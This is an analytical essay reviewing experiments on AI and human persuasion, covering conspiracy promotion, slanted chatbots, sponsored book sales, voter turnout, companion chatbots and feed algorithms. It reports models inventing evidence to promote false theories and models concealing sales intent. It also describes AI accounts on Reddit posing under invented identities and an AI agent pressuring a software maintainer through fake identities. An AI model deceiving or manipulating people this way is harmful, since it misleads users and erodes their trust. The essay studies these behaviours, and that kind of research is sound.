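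This is only weak evidence against throughput. The same analysis attributed 4.8 points to the number of words, more than half of Claude's lead, but with an interval from −1.4 to 10.9. Claude and the humans wrote such different amounts that it's hard to separate the effect of length from that of being Claude. Nobody slowed Claude down or shortened its messages, so the study can't settle the question. Claude may also have known more of the answers, and could invent better reasons for the wrong ones.

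Claude's advantage also shrank during the quiz. It began about 13 points ahead of the humans, and its lead fell by about a point with each question while the humans' influence stayed level. The decline occurred mostly when Claude argued for wrong answers. After quiz takers had stayed confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. With human partners, the two rates were nearly the same (59.1% and 60.0%).

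People therefore seem to have held a bad answer against Claude more than against a human, even though nobody had told them which one had answered. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* reports a matching result for good answers. A helpful track record made LLM advisers more persuasive but not human ones. This may be because an LLM's long, confident answers all sound alike, so people can more easily judge the next one by the last. If so, an AI's influence depends more on its record than a human stranger's does, and a short experiment could overestimate the influence of an AI that often misleads people or underestimate that of one that is usually right.

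## Experiments that change only the speaker's goal

In the quiz, Claude's lead over humans shrank mostly when it argued for wrong answers, so some goals may be harder for an AI to achieve than others. Costello and colleagues tested this by giving the same model opposite goals. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each discussed a conspiracy theory with an LLM instructed to argue for or against it. The researchers kept only people who rated their belief between 25 and 75 out of 100, which left room to move them either way. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so arguing for a theory nearly always meant misleading someone.

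### Arguing for and against a conspiracy theory

The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without most of its safeguards, and the instructions allowed it to invent evidence. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the model promoted the theory and fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against it, and the sizes of these changes did not differ significantly. In the second experiment, which used the standard GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points and fell by 12.9 points. OpenAI's safeguards made little difference, since the standard model tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations, as often as the altered one.

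This is the best evidence for the goals-only claim. Someone trying to spread the belief that aircraft spray mind-controlling chemicals and someone trying to dispel it could use the same model and have about the same influence. The result is evidence against the idea that an AI is persuasive only when it argues for something true. It doesn't show that a human with either goal would have done as well, because no humans took part as persuaders.

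The average changes were equal, but they were distributed differently. Arguing against the theory moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, while promoting it moved 7% that far. Promotion more often produced small changes, which would be more useful to an operator who wants many people to think a theory might have some truth to it than to one who needs committed believers.

People also rated the AI more highly when it misled them. In the first experiment, they gave it 6.15 out of 10 for telling them things they hadn't heard before, compared with 5.14 when it argued against the theory. They also thought its arguments were stronger and its manner more collaborative, and their trust in AI rose more. Costello and colleagues suggest that this is partly because people had chosen theories they found somewhat credible, so arguing against one challenged their judgement. Ratings of bias were about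 the same in both groups, so people apparently couldn't tell from the conversation whether the AI was misleading them.

The false beliefs were easy to correct. The researchers told the misled participants that the AI had probably given them false information, and a second chatbot then rebutted its claims one by one. In the first experiment, this reduced belief by 19.2 points, to nearly 6 points below its starting level. But the correction came within minutes and from people who had the full transcript, while someone misled by a chatbot at home may never receive a correction.

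### When the model has to be accurate

The third experiment again used the standard GPT-4o, but with instructions to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The model still reduced belief by 10.98 points when it argued against a theory, but raised belief by only 4.55 points when it argued for one. The share of its supporting claims that were clearly false fell from 22.8% in the second experiment to 5.9%.

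Part of the loss came from conversations in which the model didn't do as it was told. In 14.8% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote the theory, it did not try to, and it often ended up arguing the other side as it brought in accurate facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. If *x* is the average change in the rest, then roughly:

0.852x − 0.148 × 14.4 = 4.55, which gives x ≈ 7.8

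Without the accuracy instruction, the effect was 11.9 points. So about 4 points of the loss came from weaker arguments and about 3 from the model failing to promote the theory, although Costello and colleagues attribute the loss mostly to the second cause. This estimate is rough because it compares two separately recruited samples, and people in the third experiment were about 11 years younger on average. The gap between promoting and debunking within the third experiment is firmer evidence because that experiment randomly assigned people to one or the other.

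The remaining effect shows that a speaker can mislead with true statements, which is called *paltering*. A campaigner could truthfully tell voters that rents fell by 12% in a city that adopted a rent cap, and leave out that the city's largest employer had closed that year. Checking each claim separately wouldn't reveal the omission.

Still, the accuracy instruction greatly reduced an operator's influence when the goal was to promote a false theory, and barely reduced it when the goal was to debunk one. The equal effects in the first two experiments therefore depended on the model being free to invent evidence. If the company that builds a model can remove that freedom, the model will work better for some goals than for others, whoever uses it.

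### A model that would not promote conspiracies

The fourth experiment suggests that a builder can do this. It used four newer models with their normal safeguards, and the instructions again allowed them to invent evidence. The table covers the conversations in which each model was told to promote the theory.

| Model | Tried to promote the theory | Supporting claims that were false | Change in belief |
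|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of these conversations and refused outright in 15.6%. Influence therefore ranged from 23 points in the intended direction to 14 points in the opposite direction, even though the goal and instructions were the same.

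The other models also differed in a way that goals alone don't easily explain. Claude moved people about 7 points further than Gemini when promoting a theory, but about 8 points less when arguing against one (17.1 versus 25.3). Judging from the published intervals, each gap is a little over two standard errors. Gemini's refusals could explain some of the first gap but not the second. This is one of several possible comparisons between the models, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

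A defender of the goals-only claim could correctly reply that operators can switch models. Three of the four models followed their instructions. One company's safeguards protect the users of its own products, but a determined propagandist can use another company's model unless other companies adopt the same safeguards. Costello and colleagues also describe their accuracy instruction as a proof of concept, not a safeguard that would stop determined misuse.

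### Models with a partisan slant

On most political questions, neither side depends on invented evidence. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 a liberal slant, a conservative slant or no slant. The 299 participants were Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans, and weren't told which version they had.

In one task, people asked the model about obscure topics, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to end than ordinary marriage. On topics that conservatives tend to support, Democrats who used the conservative version had about 2.7 times the odds of a larger shift in favour as Democrats who used the neutral version. Republicans who used the liberal version had less than half the odds of Republicans who used the neutral version.

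In the other task, people acted as a mayor dividing money among four services, and could revise their budget after discussing it with the model. Democrats who talked to the conservative version cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and gave veterans' services 5.5 points more. Republicans who talked to the liberal version cut public safety by 6.6 points and gave education 5.0 points more. So the same model could move people toward either party's priorities, even if they supported the other one.

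The versions differed more in what they talked about than in how they argued. Fisher and colleagues had GPT-4 classify the persuasion techniques in the budget conversations, such as appeals to values or authority, and the difference between versions narrowly missed statistical significance. But the conservative version talked more about security, and the liberal one more about fairness. This fits the goals-only claim, since the goal changed which considerations the model raised while its methods stayed much the same.

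However, a model can influence people without such a goal. On topics that liberals tend to support, the neutral version moved members of both parties in the liberal direction, and the liberal version moved them no further. The neutral version had no instructions to take a side, and it declined to take a position on 76% of the questions in a standard political test. An operator may have to measure a system's influence to learn its direction, as with a feed that ranks posts by attention.

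About 54% of the people who used a slanted version recognised the slant, and they moved about as much as those who didn't. This can be reconciled with DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, in which party warnings reduced persuasion by about a quarter. That experiment had seven times as many participants, so Fisher and colleagues could easily have missed a reduction of that size. They also asked about bias after the conversation and couldn't randomise who noticed it, so the people who noticed may have differed from the rest in other ways. Timing may also explain the difference, if a warning before a conversation puts people on guard but noticing the slant halfway through comes too late to matter.

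### Selling books

A company may want a sale without caring what the customer believes. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some people used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top, and others chatted with one of five AI models.

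When a chatbot showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally, 26.8% of people picked a sponsored one. That was not significantly more than the 22.4% who did on the search page. When the chatbot had instructions to persuade people to pick sponsored books, 61.2% did. The chat window and the placement of the books were the same in both chatbot conditions, so the seller's goal accounts for the 34-point difference between them.

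The effect was similar across the five models, but this adds only weak support for the goals-only claim because only about 80 people used each model in each condition. Two models could have differed by nearly 15 points without the difference being statistically significant, even before correcting for multiple comparisons.

The models wrote 67 more words about each sponsored book, and they gave the other books brief, flat descriptions with warnings attached. They relied little on lying, since outright false claims were only 3 percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than in descriptions of the others. Conversations with more warnings more often ended with a sponsored choice, but the warnings may not have been the cause, because the models decided when to use them. An instruction to make only accurate claims greatly limited the promotion of conspiracies, but it would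 probably do little here, because a model can serve the seller's goal by truthfully praising a good sponsored book.

Salvi and colleagues also tested disclosure. People in another group read beforehand that the chatbot would promote some products, and saw a "Sponsored" label next to those products. They still chose a sponsored book 55.5% of the time, 5.7 points less than without the disclosure. That reduction was not significant, but the published standard errors imply an interval from a reduction of about 12.5 points to an increase of 1, so the disclosure could have removed up to about a third of what the persuasion added. The comparison is somewhat uncertain because the researchers ran this condition about two weeks after the original one, with newly recruited people. The models also sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

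Telling the models to hide their intent had a larger effect than telling the customers about that intent. The share of customers who chose a sponsored book fell to 40.7%, because the models had to praise less and treat the other books more fairly. Of these customers, 14.6% reported noticing bias, compared with 22.3% when the models persuaded openly. A seller who wants to avoid suspicion therefore loses some sales, but still sells far more than with placement alone.

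Afterwards, people could keep their book or take $1 instead. About a third kept the book, with no significant differences between the groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the persuasion produced real conviction. The evidence for that is weak, because most people in every group took the dollar, so few seem to have cared much about their choice. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and let people choose again, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. In the search page group, it fell by 1.2 points, which was not significant.

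### Changing minds and getting people to act

Choosing a free book takes little commitment, and most of the other experiments measured only opinions. Tappin and his co-authors had AI models ask 14,779 people in the UK to sign real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and electoral reform. Signing required a name and an email address. The models raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other, compared with a conversation about something else.

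In the first study, telling the model to give facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions, but the effects on signing were about the same (12 and 13 points, respectively). In the second study, giving facts about the issue raised signing by 16.2 points, the least of the eight strategies. Helping people plan when and how to act raised it by 21.2 points, and letting the model combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7. The link between claim density and persuasion may hold for opinions but not for actions.

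Opinions changed mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who did. A campaign that wants signatures should therefore talk to different people from one that wants to change opinions, even if both support the same cause.

The lack of a correlation between effects on opinion and effects on signing is less certain than it sounds, because Tappin and his co-authors compared only 15 conditions in the first study and eight in the second. A correlation of 0.5 in the first study would still fit the data. The contrast between the information strategy and the others is more convincing, because it appeared in both studies.

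Costello and colleagues found a similar gap between private belief and public speech. In their fourth experiment, people wrote an imaginary social media post about their conspiracy theory before and after the chat, and rated how likely they would be to share it. After the AI argued against the theory, the share who would post in favour of it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. After Claude or Grok promoted the theory, the share who would post in favour rose by less than 9 points, a rise that was not quite statistically significant. Spreading a doubtful story can damage a person's reputation, so people may half believe a theory and still not want to repeat it. An AI that debunks conspiracies could therefore influence what people read online more than one that promotes them, even if both change private beliefs equally well.

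### A ban on methods

Law can restrict methods of influence without singling out particular influencers or goals. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use certain techniques to distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the original proposal covered only subliminal techniques, such as images shown too briefly to notice. The final text also covers purposefully manipulative and deceptive techniques.

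The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain what a regulator would have to establish:

- Someone sold, supplied or used an AI system.
- The system used a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
- The technique had the aim or effect of substantially reducing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decided differently.
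- The decision caused significant harm, or was reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the decision and the harm. The maximum fine is €35 million or, for companies, 7% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

The guidelines cover a system that learns manipulative techniques from its training data, or because they improve its performance, even if nobody intended the manipulation. However, a builder who took proper precautions may not be liable for merely incidental behaviour. The guidelines also expect builders to include safeguards and operators not to bypass them. Misleading people with true statements (paltering) could also fall under the ban, because the EU's Court of Justice has held in consumer cases that accurate information can mislead if a trader presents it in a distorting way.

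The chatbot that hid its sales pitch shows how hard the last condition is to meet. A regulator could argue that it deceived customers and changed their decisions. The experiment can't show which customers would have chosen differently, but the guidelines draw on consumer law, which requires only that a practice be likely to affect an average consumer's decision. However, the books cost no more than $10, and Recital 29, in the Act's preamble, describes significant harms as including important adverse effects on health or financial interests. The same sales methods might break the law if a chatbot used them to sell risky loans.

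Political persuasion would be harder to bring under the ban. A voter who changes her mind about rent caps after a slanted conversation has not obviously suffered significant harm. The European Commission also says that the ban does not cover lawful persuasion and that regulators should interpret it narrowly. A false claim that leads someone to refuse medical treatment would more clearly fall under the ban. The ban applies to any operator, including a charity or a foreign state, but only if an AI system uses the technique, so a human canvasser who told the same lie could be punished only under another law.

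## Friends, strangers and invented identities

Most of the experiments so far paired people with strangers, because researchers can't easily assign someone a friend. Elections let researchers test the influence of people voters already know, because a campaign can randomise which voters get a reminder from someone they know, and public records in the United States show who voted.

### Friends' faces on Facebook

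On 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, Facebook put a reminder to vote at the top of nearly every adult American user's feed. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) compares three groups of users. About 60 million people saw the reminder with a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button, a count of the users who had clicked it, and small photographs of up to six friends who had. Another 611,044 people saw the same message without the photographs of friends, and 613,096 saw no message. The researchers matched 6.3 million users to voting records.

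Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher when the message showed friends' faces than when it didn't (standard error 0.17, 95% interval about 0.06 to 0.72). Turnout was the same with the faceless message as with no message (a difference of 0.00 points), but the interval runs from about −0.55 to 0.55, so the faceless message could have had some effect.

Facebook sent both versions, with the same goal and nearly the same words. If the faces made the difference because they belonged to friends, the result is evidence against the claim that only goals matter. Friendship is the most likely explanation, but no group saw strangers' faces, and photographs may attract attention whoever is in them. Both versions also showed the counter, so learning that many other people had voted can't explain the difference.

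The faces had a larger effect on whether people said they had voted than on turnout. Among users who saw the faces, 20.04% clicked "I Voted", compared with 17.96% of those who didn't see them. That gap is about five times the gap in turnout. Clicking the button told a user's friends that she had voted, whether or not she had.

The message also seems to have affected recipients' close friends. Bond and colleagues classed a friendship as close if it was in the top fifth for interaction on the site, which gave the average user about 10 close friends and 139 others. For each close friend who received the message with faces, a person was 0.224 percentage points more likely to vote. Chance alone would usually produce a figure between −0.181 and 0.174. Messages to other friends had no detectable effect on the person's turnout. By this estimate, the message brought out about 60,000 voters directly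 and another 280,000 through close friends.

The second number may be too high. If the effect had spread only through people whom the message prompted to vote, each of them would have needed a better than even chance of bringing along any given close friend (0.224 ÷ 0.39 ≈ 0.57), which is hard to believe. But people who would have voted anyway may also have seen the message and reminded their friends.

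Facebook repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election. In *Social influence and political mobilization*, Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017) found that the full set of messages raised turnout by 0.24 percentage points (interval 0.03 to 0.44) after adjusting for whether people had voted in 2010. Without that adjustment, the estimate was 0.17 points and the interval included zero. Each close friend who saw the banner added about 0.10 points, again more than chance would usually produce. But every version in 2012 mentioned friends, so the experiment didn't retest whether the faces mattered.

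### Texts from friends and from strangers

On Facebook, the company delivered the message and friends only appeared in it. In the 2018 US midterm elections, people texted their friends themselves through an app called Outvote. A user queued contacts from her phone, and the app offered a ready-made text for each one. In queues of five or more, it secretly skipped a random 5% of the contacts. In *Assessing the Effects of Friend-to-Friend Texting on Turnout*, Schein, Vafa and colleagues (2021) used these skips to measure how the texts affected turnout.

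The skips made a weak experiment, because many users gave up before reaching the end of their queue, and some noticed a missing friend and added her again. The researchers narrowed the sample to 27,464 people whose voting records they could match reliably and who were fairly near the front of a queue. Of the people the app didn't skip, 42.7% got a text, compared with 17.3% of those it did skip. Not being skipped therefore raised the chance of getting a text by only 25.4 percentage points. Turnout was 78.88% in the first group and 75.86% in the second. To find the effect of an actual text, the researchers divided one difference by the other:

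(78.88 − 75.86) ÷ 0.254 ≈ 11.9 points

Adjusting for 85 characteristics, such as age and past voting, reduced this to 8.3 points, with an interval from 1.2 to 15.3. The interval is wide partly because the skipped group had only 1,454 people.

Texts from strangers raise turnout much less. *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds* (Northeastern Global News, 2026) describes an experiment with about 7.1 million people in the same midterms, where texts sent with the non-profit Vote.org raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points. *Examining Voting Spillover Effects of Text Message Reminders* (Lindgren, Nyman and Oskarsson, 2025) reports that texts sent to 250,000 people in Sweden, from a university project that few of them can have heard of, raised turnout in the 2019 European election by 0.3 points. Schein and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which organisations'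 texts raised turnout by an average of 0.44 points.

About 98% of the friends' texts were the app's default message or a slight variation, so their wording was not very personal. The most common wording came from Vote.org itself, though it began by saying that the sender was reminding all her friends to vote, which a stranger couldn't honestly write. Wording can also make a difference when strangers send the text. VoteAmerica's *We sent 25 million "cold" text messages and ran 16 different RCTs*, a summary of Vote.org's texts to strangers in 2018, reports a gain of 0.50 points from a text saying that voting records are public, compared with 0.11 from the standard text. But differences of that size can't account for 8 points.

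Still, the two kinds of text went to different people. Outvote's users chose whom to remind, and probably chose friends who would listen. Vote.org, according to VoteAmerica, aimed its texts at people of colour and unmarried women who had no connection to the organisation. Nobody randomly assigned voters to hear from a friend or a stranger.

The friends' result also shrank when the researchers tried again. Schein, Blei and Green, in a follow-up paper with almost the same title, studied the 2020 presidential election. They randomised the order of the queue instead of skipping people, and estimated an effect of 2.2 points, with an interval that includes zero. They suggest that reminders matter less in an election with record turnout. Chance could also explain the drop, since the difference between the two estimates is only about 1.4 standard errors. If we weight each estimate by its precision,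 the average is:

(8.26 ÷ 3.61² + 2.21 ÷ 2.30²) ÷ (1 ÷ 3.61² + 1 ÷ 2.30²) ≈ 4.0 points

The interval for this average runs from about 0.2 to 7.8. A friend's text probably has a larger effect than a stranger's, but these two experiments don't quite rule out that the effects are equal.

Other experiments suggest that the effect depends on how much effort the friend makes. In Green and McClellan's *Turnout Nation* (2020), 43 volunteers each took responsibility for getting about ten friends, relatives or neighbours to vote in local elections. The volunteers contacted them repeatedly, often by phone or in person, and turnout rose by 13.2 percentage points. In Vote Rev Action Fund's *High traffic on-the-spot relational turnout* (2023), canvassers stopped pedestrians before a Georgia runoff election and asked each of them to text five friends or relatives on the spot. Turnout among those friends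 and relatives was only 0.51 percentage points higher than in the control group.

| Source | Who made contact | Effect on turnout (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northeastern Global News | Strangers by text, US 2018 | 0.25 | not given |
| Lindgren and colleagues | Strangers by text, Sweden 2019 | 0.3 | 0.13 to 0.48 |
| Vote Rev Action Fund | Friends by text, prompted in the street, Georgia 2022 | 0.51 | about −0.2 to 1.2 |
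| Schein and colleagues | Friends by text, US 2020 | 2.2 | −2.3 to 6.7 |
| Schein and colleagues | Friends by text, US 2018 | 8.3 | 1.2 to 15.3 |
| Green and McClellan | Friends by repeated contact, US 2019 | 13.2 | about 6.9 to 19.5 |

The two estimates from Schein and colleagues cover only people who got a text because of the randomisation, while the others average over everyone the senders were supposed to reach. This difference slightly exaggerates the contrast. The comparable average for 2018 is 2.1 points, with an interval from about 0.3 to 3.9.

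Friends may be more effective because, as Green and McClellan point out, they can reach the voter more easily, are more credible when they say an election is important, and are likely to see the voter again, which makes a promise to vote harder to break. A campaign can most easily match the first of these advantages, by buying better phone numbers.

### Can an AI acquire a friend's position?

An AI can influence people through their friends by writing messages for those friends to send. Outvote's users supplied their names and relationships but almost none of the words, so software could have written every text without changing much. A campaign that wants this kind of influence needs people who agree to send the messages and then do it, and reminding them may not help. *High-traffic relational pledge collection* (2024) describes a trial in which people had promised to remind up to five friends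 to vote. Sending them reminders of that promise made a negligible difference to their friends' turnout.

A chatbot might also build its own relationship with a user. Companion chatbots are designed for this, and people become attached to them. In 2025, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues reported month-long randomised trials with 3,532 participants, some of whom talked to models adjusted to seek a relationship. People enjoyed these models less over time, yet showed growing signs of attachment. Another 2025 trial, by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, followed 981 chatbot users for four weeks. Those who chose to spend more time with the chatbot tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, although lonely people may have used it more.

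These results are about attachment, and someone can be attached to a chatbot without taking its advice on how to vote. To test persuasion directly, researchers could give people a chatbot companion for a month, randomise how warm it is, and then have it argue for a rent cap.

Liking an influencer is a poor substitute for that test. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026), 1,000 people spent three to five minutes discussing a topic such as space exploration with a version of GPT-5. The researchers randomly instructed the model to argue for or against a proposal on that topic, and to be extroverted or introverted. People rated the model as more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive when it shared their opinion. Matching their personality had little effect, and introverts gave the introverted model lower ratings for trust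 and competence.

But people can find a chatbot persuasive without changing their minds. If someone already supports space exploration, a model that agrees with her has little left to persuade her of, however convincing she finds it. People can also think less of a chatbot and still be persuaded by it. Americans thought a chatbot was less honest when it was supposedly Chinese, but they moved about as far toward its position. Agreeing with someone for months might still make a chatbot more persuasive when it later disagrees with her about something important. A five-minute conversation can't show whether that happens.

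The evidence on repeated advice is better because researchers have measured persuasion itself. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, people answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each. In the first four conversations, some people had an LLM that always argued for the right answer, and others had one that always argued for the wrong answer. The fifth conversation showed how much influence the adviser still had.

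When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the helpful LLM 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the unhelpful LLM persuaded them 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%, a difference that was not significant. So people did not learn from the conversations alone which adviser to trust. They also tended to rely heavily on the LLM at first and then less if it proved wrong, rather than rely on it more as it proved right.

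A good track record helped a conversational LLM no more than it helped a bare hint that gave the answer. This suggests that people were learning that a source was reliable, as they would with a thermometer, rather than forming a relationship with it. But the experiment was short, and five quiz questions are too few for a friendship to form. The one sign that likeability matters was that flattery was the strategy most strongly associated with success. However, the advisers chose when to flatter, so flattery may not have caused the success.

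An AI can therefore earn the influence that comes from being right, provided that people find out when it is right. On many questions, people don't get that feedback. A voter who takes a chatbot's advice on rent caps may wait years to see what happens to rents, and even then she won't know what would have happened without the cap.

### Invented identities on Reddit

Claiming an identity is quicker than earning one. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Some accounts posed as people with a personal stake in the subject, including a male rape survivor, a trauma counsellor, and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement.

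Forum users award a "delta" to a commenter who changes their view, and the researchers measured persuasion by counting how often their comments earned one. They used three versions of the AI. The first was given only the post. The second was also given guesses about the author's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from the author's posting history. The researchers trained the third on past comments that had earned deltas.

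According to a draft summary of the results, the first version earned deltas 17% of the time, the second 18% and the third 9%. Ordinary human commenters earned them about 3% of the time. No users had raised concerns that the accounts might be AI, according to the draft.

The comparison with humans is weak. The researchers randomised which version of the AI replied to a post, but not whether an AI or a human did. Many people on such forums write quick remarks without seriously hoping to change anyone's mind, while every AI comment was written to win a delta. Deltas are also given publicly and may partly reflect politeness. They don't show how much someone's view changed or for how long.

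The study provides even less evidence about false identities, because it didn't vary them. To test whether posing as a counsellor helped, the researchers would have had to post the same argument with and without the claim. The AI may have done well because of its arguments, as it did in controlled experiments with strangers, and the invented biographies may have added little. Knowing about the audience does seem to have added little, since the first two versions were only a percentage point apart.

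The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, after the researchers had told them about it. The forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments. The researchers had not asked users for consent, but their instructions told the AI that users had given informed consent. The researchers argued that they had checked each comment for harm before posting it, and that disclosure would have made the study impossible. But a university ethics committee had advised them beforehand to tell participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, and the moderators found that the researchers had later changed the design without consulting the committee again.

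The moderators filed a complaint, Reddit threatened legal action, and the university formally warned the lead researcher. The researchers then agreed not to publish. The percentages therefore come from a draft that never went through peer review, and other researchers can't check them against the data.

A person with something to protect may be harder to influence through fake identities. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent had used fake identities to pressure a software maintainer, who refused.

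### What happens when someone checks

How much a false identity can achieve depends on which part of the influence relies on it. Suppose a campaign's software texts a tenant, "It's Anna from the third floor. Are you coming to vote on the rent cap?" If the tenant plans to go because she doesn't want to let Anna down, she loses that reason once she calls Anna and learns that Anna didn't send the text, and the campaign may lose her vote as well. If the text also included a figure that she looked up and found to be true, she still has that reason to vote after she learns who sent it. Raven draws this distinction between information and the other bases of power.

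Some identities are much easier to check than others. The tenant can knock on Anna's door, but readers of an anonymous forum have no similar way to check that a poster is a rape survivor, and most would think it cruel to ask for proof. Fake survivors can therefore go undetected for longer, and once they come to light, people have reason to doubt real survivors too, because they can't tell the two apart.

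An influencer that fakes its identity therefore benefits only until someone checks, but that may be long enough. The tenant can stop trusting the number as soon as she meets Anna on the stairs, though she will already have voted if they meet the day after the election.

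## Platforms and campaigns under different operators

A campaign can pose as an ordinary person, but that doesn't give it a platform's control over what users see. Researchers can't randomise who owns a platform, so they have to judge how much this control adds to influence from other evidence. They can use experiments that change the feed while the owner stays the same, comparisons of a platform before and after a sale, and records of what campaigns posted and who saw it.

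### Turning a feed's algorithm off and on

Around the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to give some users a feed that showed the newest posts first. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part for three months. Users with the newest-first feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political posts, but their political attitudes and their hostility toward the other party did not detectably change. This seemed to show that ranking has little political influence, whoever controls it.

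Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the same change and its reverse in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. They randomly assigned active American users of X, formerly Twitter, to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. The study was completed by 4,965 people. About three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand, so the assignment switched the algorithm off for some people and on for others. The table compares each of these groups with people who started on the same feed and stayed on it.

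| Outcome | Algorithm switched on (points) | 95% interval | Algorithm switched off (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | 0.7 to 9.7 | −1.6 |
| Prioritised issues that Republicans stress | +4.7 | 0.7 to 8.7 | +0.9 |
| Thought the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | 0.8 to 10.2 | −1.0 |
| Had no positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | 1.8 to 13.0 | −0.8 |
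| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | 0.5 to 7.0 | +0.2 |

None of the changes in the last column was significant. On an index that combined all the questions about policy and current events, switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (interval 0.04 to 0.21). Switching it off moved them 0.02 in the same direction, and the published *p*-value implies an interval from about −0.03 to 0.06. If the algorithm influenced people only while they used it, the two effects should cancel out. Their sum, divided by its standard error, is:

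(0.124 + 0.017) ÷ √(0.043² + 0.023²) ≈ 2.9

The asymmetry is therefore unlikely to be due to chance. Gauthier and colleagues think it arises because the algorithm changes whom people follow. It showed people posts from accounts they hadn't chosen, and some began following conservative activists. By the end, the share of posts from conservative accounts in these people's chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher, an increase of 60%. Turning the algorithm off doesn't undo this, because people keep following the accounts they found through it.

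That would also explain why Guess and colleagues found no effect, since most Facebook users had used the algorithmic feed for years. But people who choose a chronological feed may be unusual. On X they were older, better educated and more interested in news. Adjusting for those differences didn't change the results, but people who deliberately avoid an algorithm may react to it in different ways that a survey doesn't capture.

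Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that effects of 0.08 to 0.12 standard deviations are small by the usual conventions but appeared after only seven weeks. Seven years might not do much more, because the algorithm may have most of its effect when people first encounter it. The experiment found no change in which party people identified with or how they felt about the other party. The effects seemed to come mostly from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to be sure.

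These two studies don't show that X's owner influences people and Facebook's doesn't. Turning the algorithm off had no detectable political effect on either platform, and the Meta experiment didn't test turning it on. The studies also took place in different years. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Meta had emergency measures against misinformation in force around the 2020 election, so its default feed may have contained less misinformation than usual.

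*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) comes closest to an experiment that changes a feed's operator. The researchers used a browser extension to reorder the posts in X's feed. For some people they raised posts that expressed anti-democratic attitudes or hostility toward the other party, and for others they lowered them. This changed affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel toward their own party than toward the other. It also changed people's mood while they scrolled. Ratings of anger rose by 5.1 points among people who saw more of these posts and fell by 5.1 points among people who saw fewer, but the differences in mood had faded by the end of the experiment.

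Outside researchers changed the influence of X's feed by changing its ranking rule, while X's owner stayed the same. This fits the claim that only goals matter among operators with equal access to people. But the researchers could reorder feeds only for people who agreed to install their software, whereas X's engineers can reorder everyone's feed without asking.

### X before and after its sale

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, so researchers can compare the same network under two owners. In the feeds that Gauthier and colleagues collected in 2023, conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. Liberal posts were more common in both, at 33.0% and 32.0%. Posts from news organisations made up 11.3% of the algorithmic feed and 26.7% of the chronological one. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), an audit that put people on each feed for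 a week, also found less news in the algorithmic feed, though it was of better quality. Switching feeds affected people's behaviour more than their attitudes and beliefs about their information.

*Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) reports that Twitter had a similar conservative tilt before Musk owned it, so the tilt may not be his doing, even though he endorsed Trump in July 2024. The company had kept nearly two million daily users on a chronological feed as a control group. In six of the seven countries it studied, ranking amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left.

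Both owners may have wanted to keep people on the site. Posts in the 2023 algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological feed. If conservative posts attracted more reactions, a rule that favours popular posts would have promoted them under any owner. We can't tell whether the tilt grew after the sale, because the 2021 research compared how much ranking amplified political groups, while Gauthier and colleagues measured the share of each kind of post in people's feeds.

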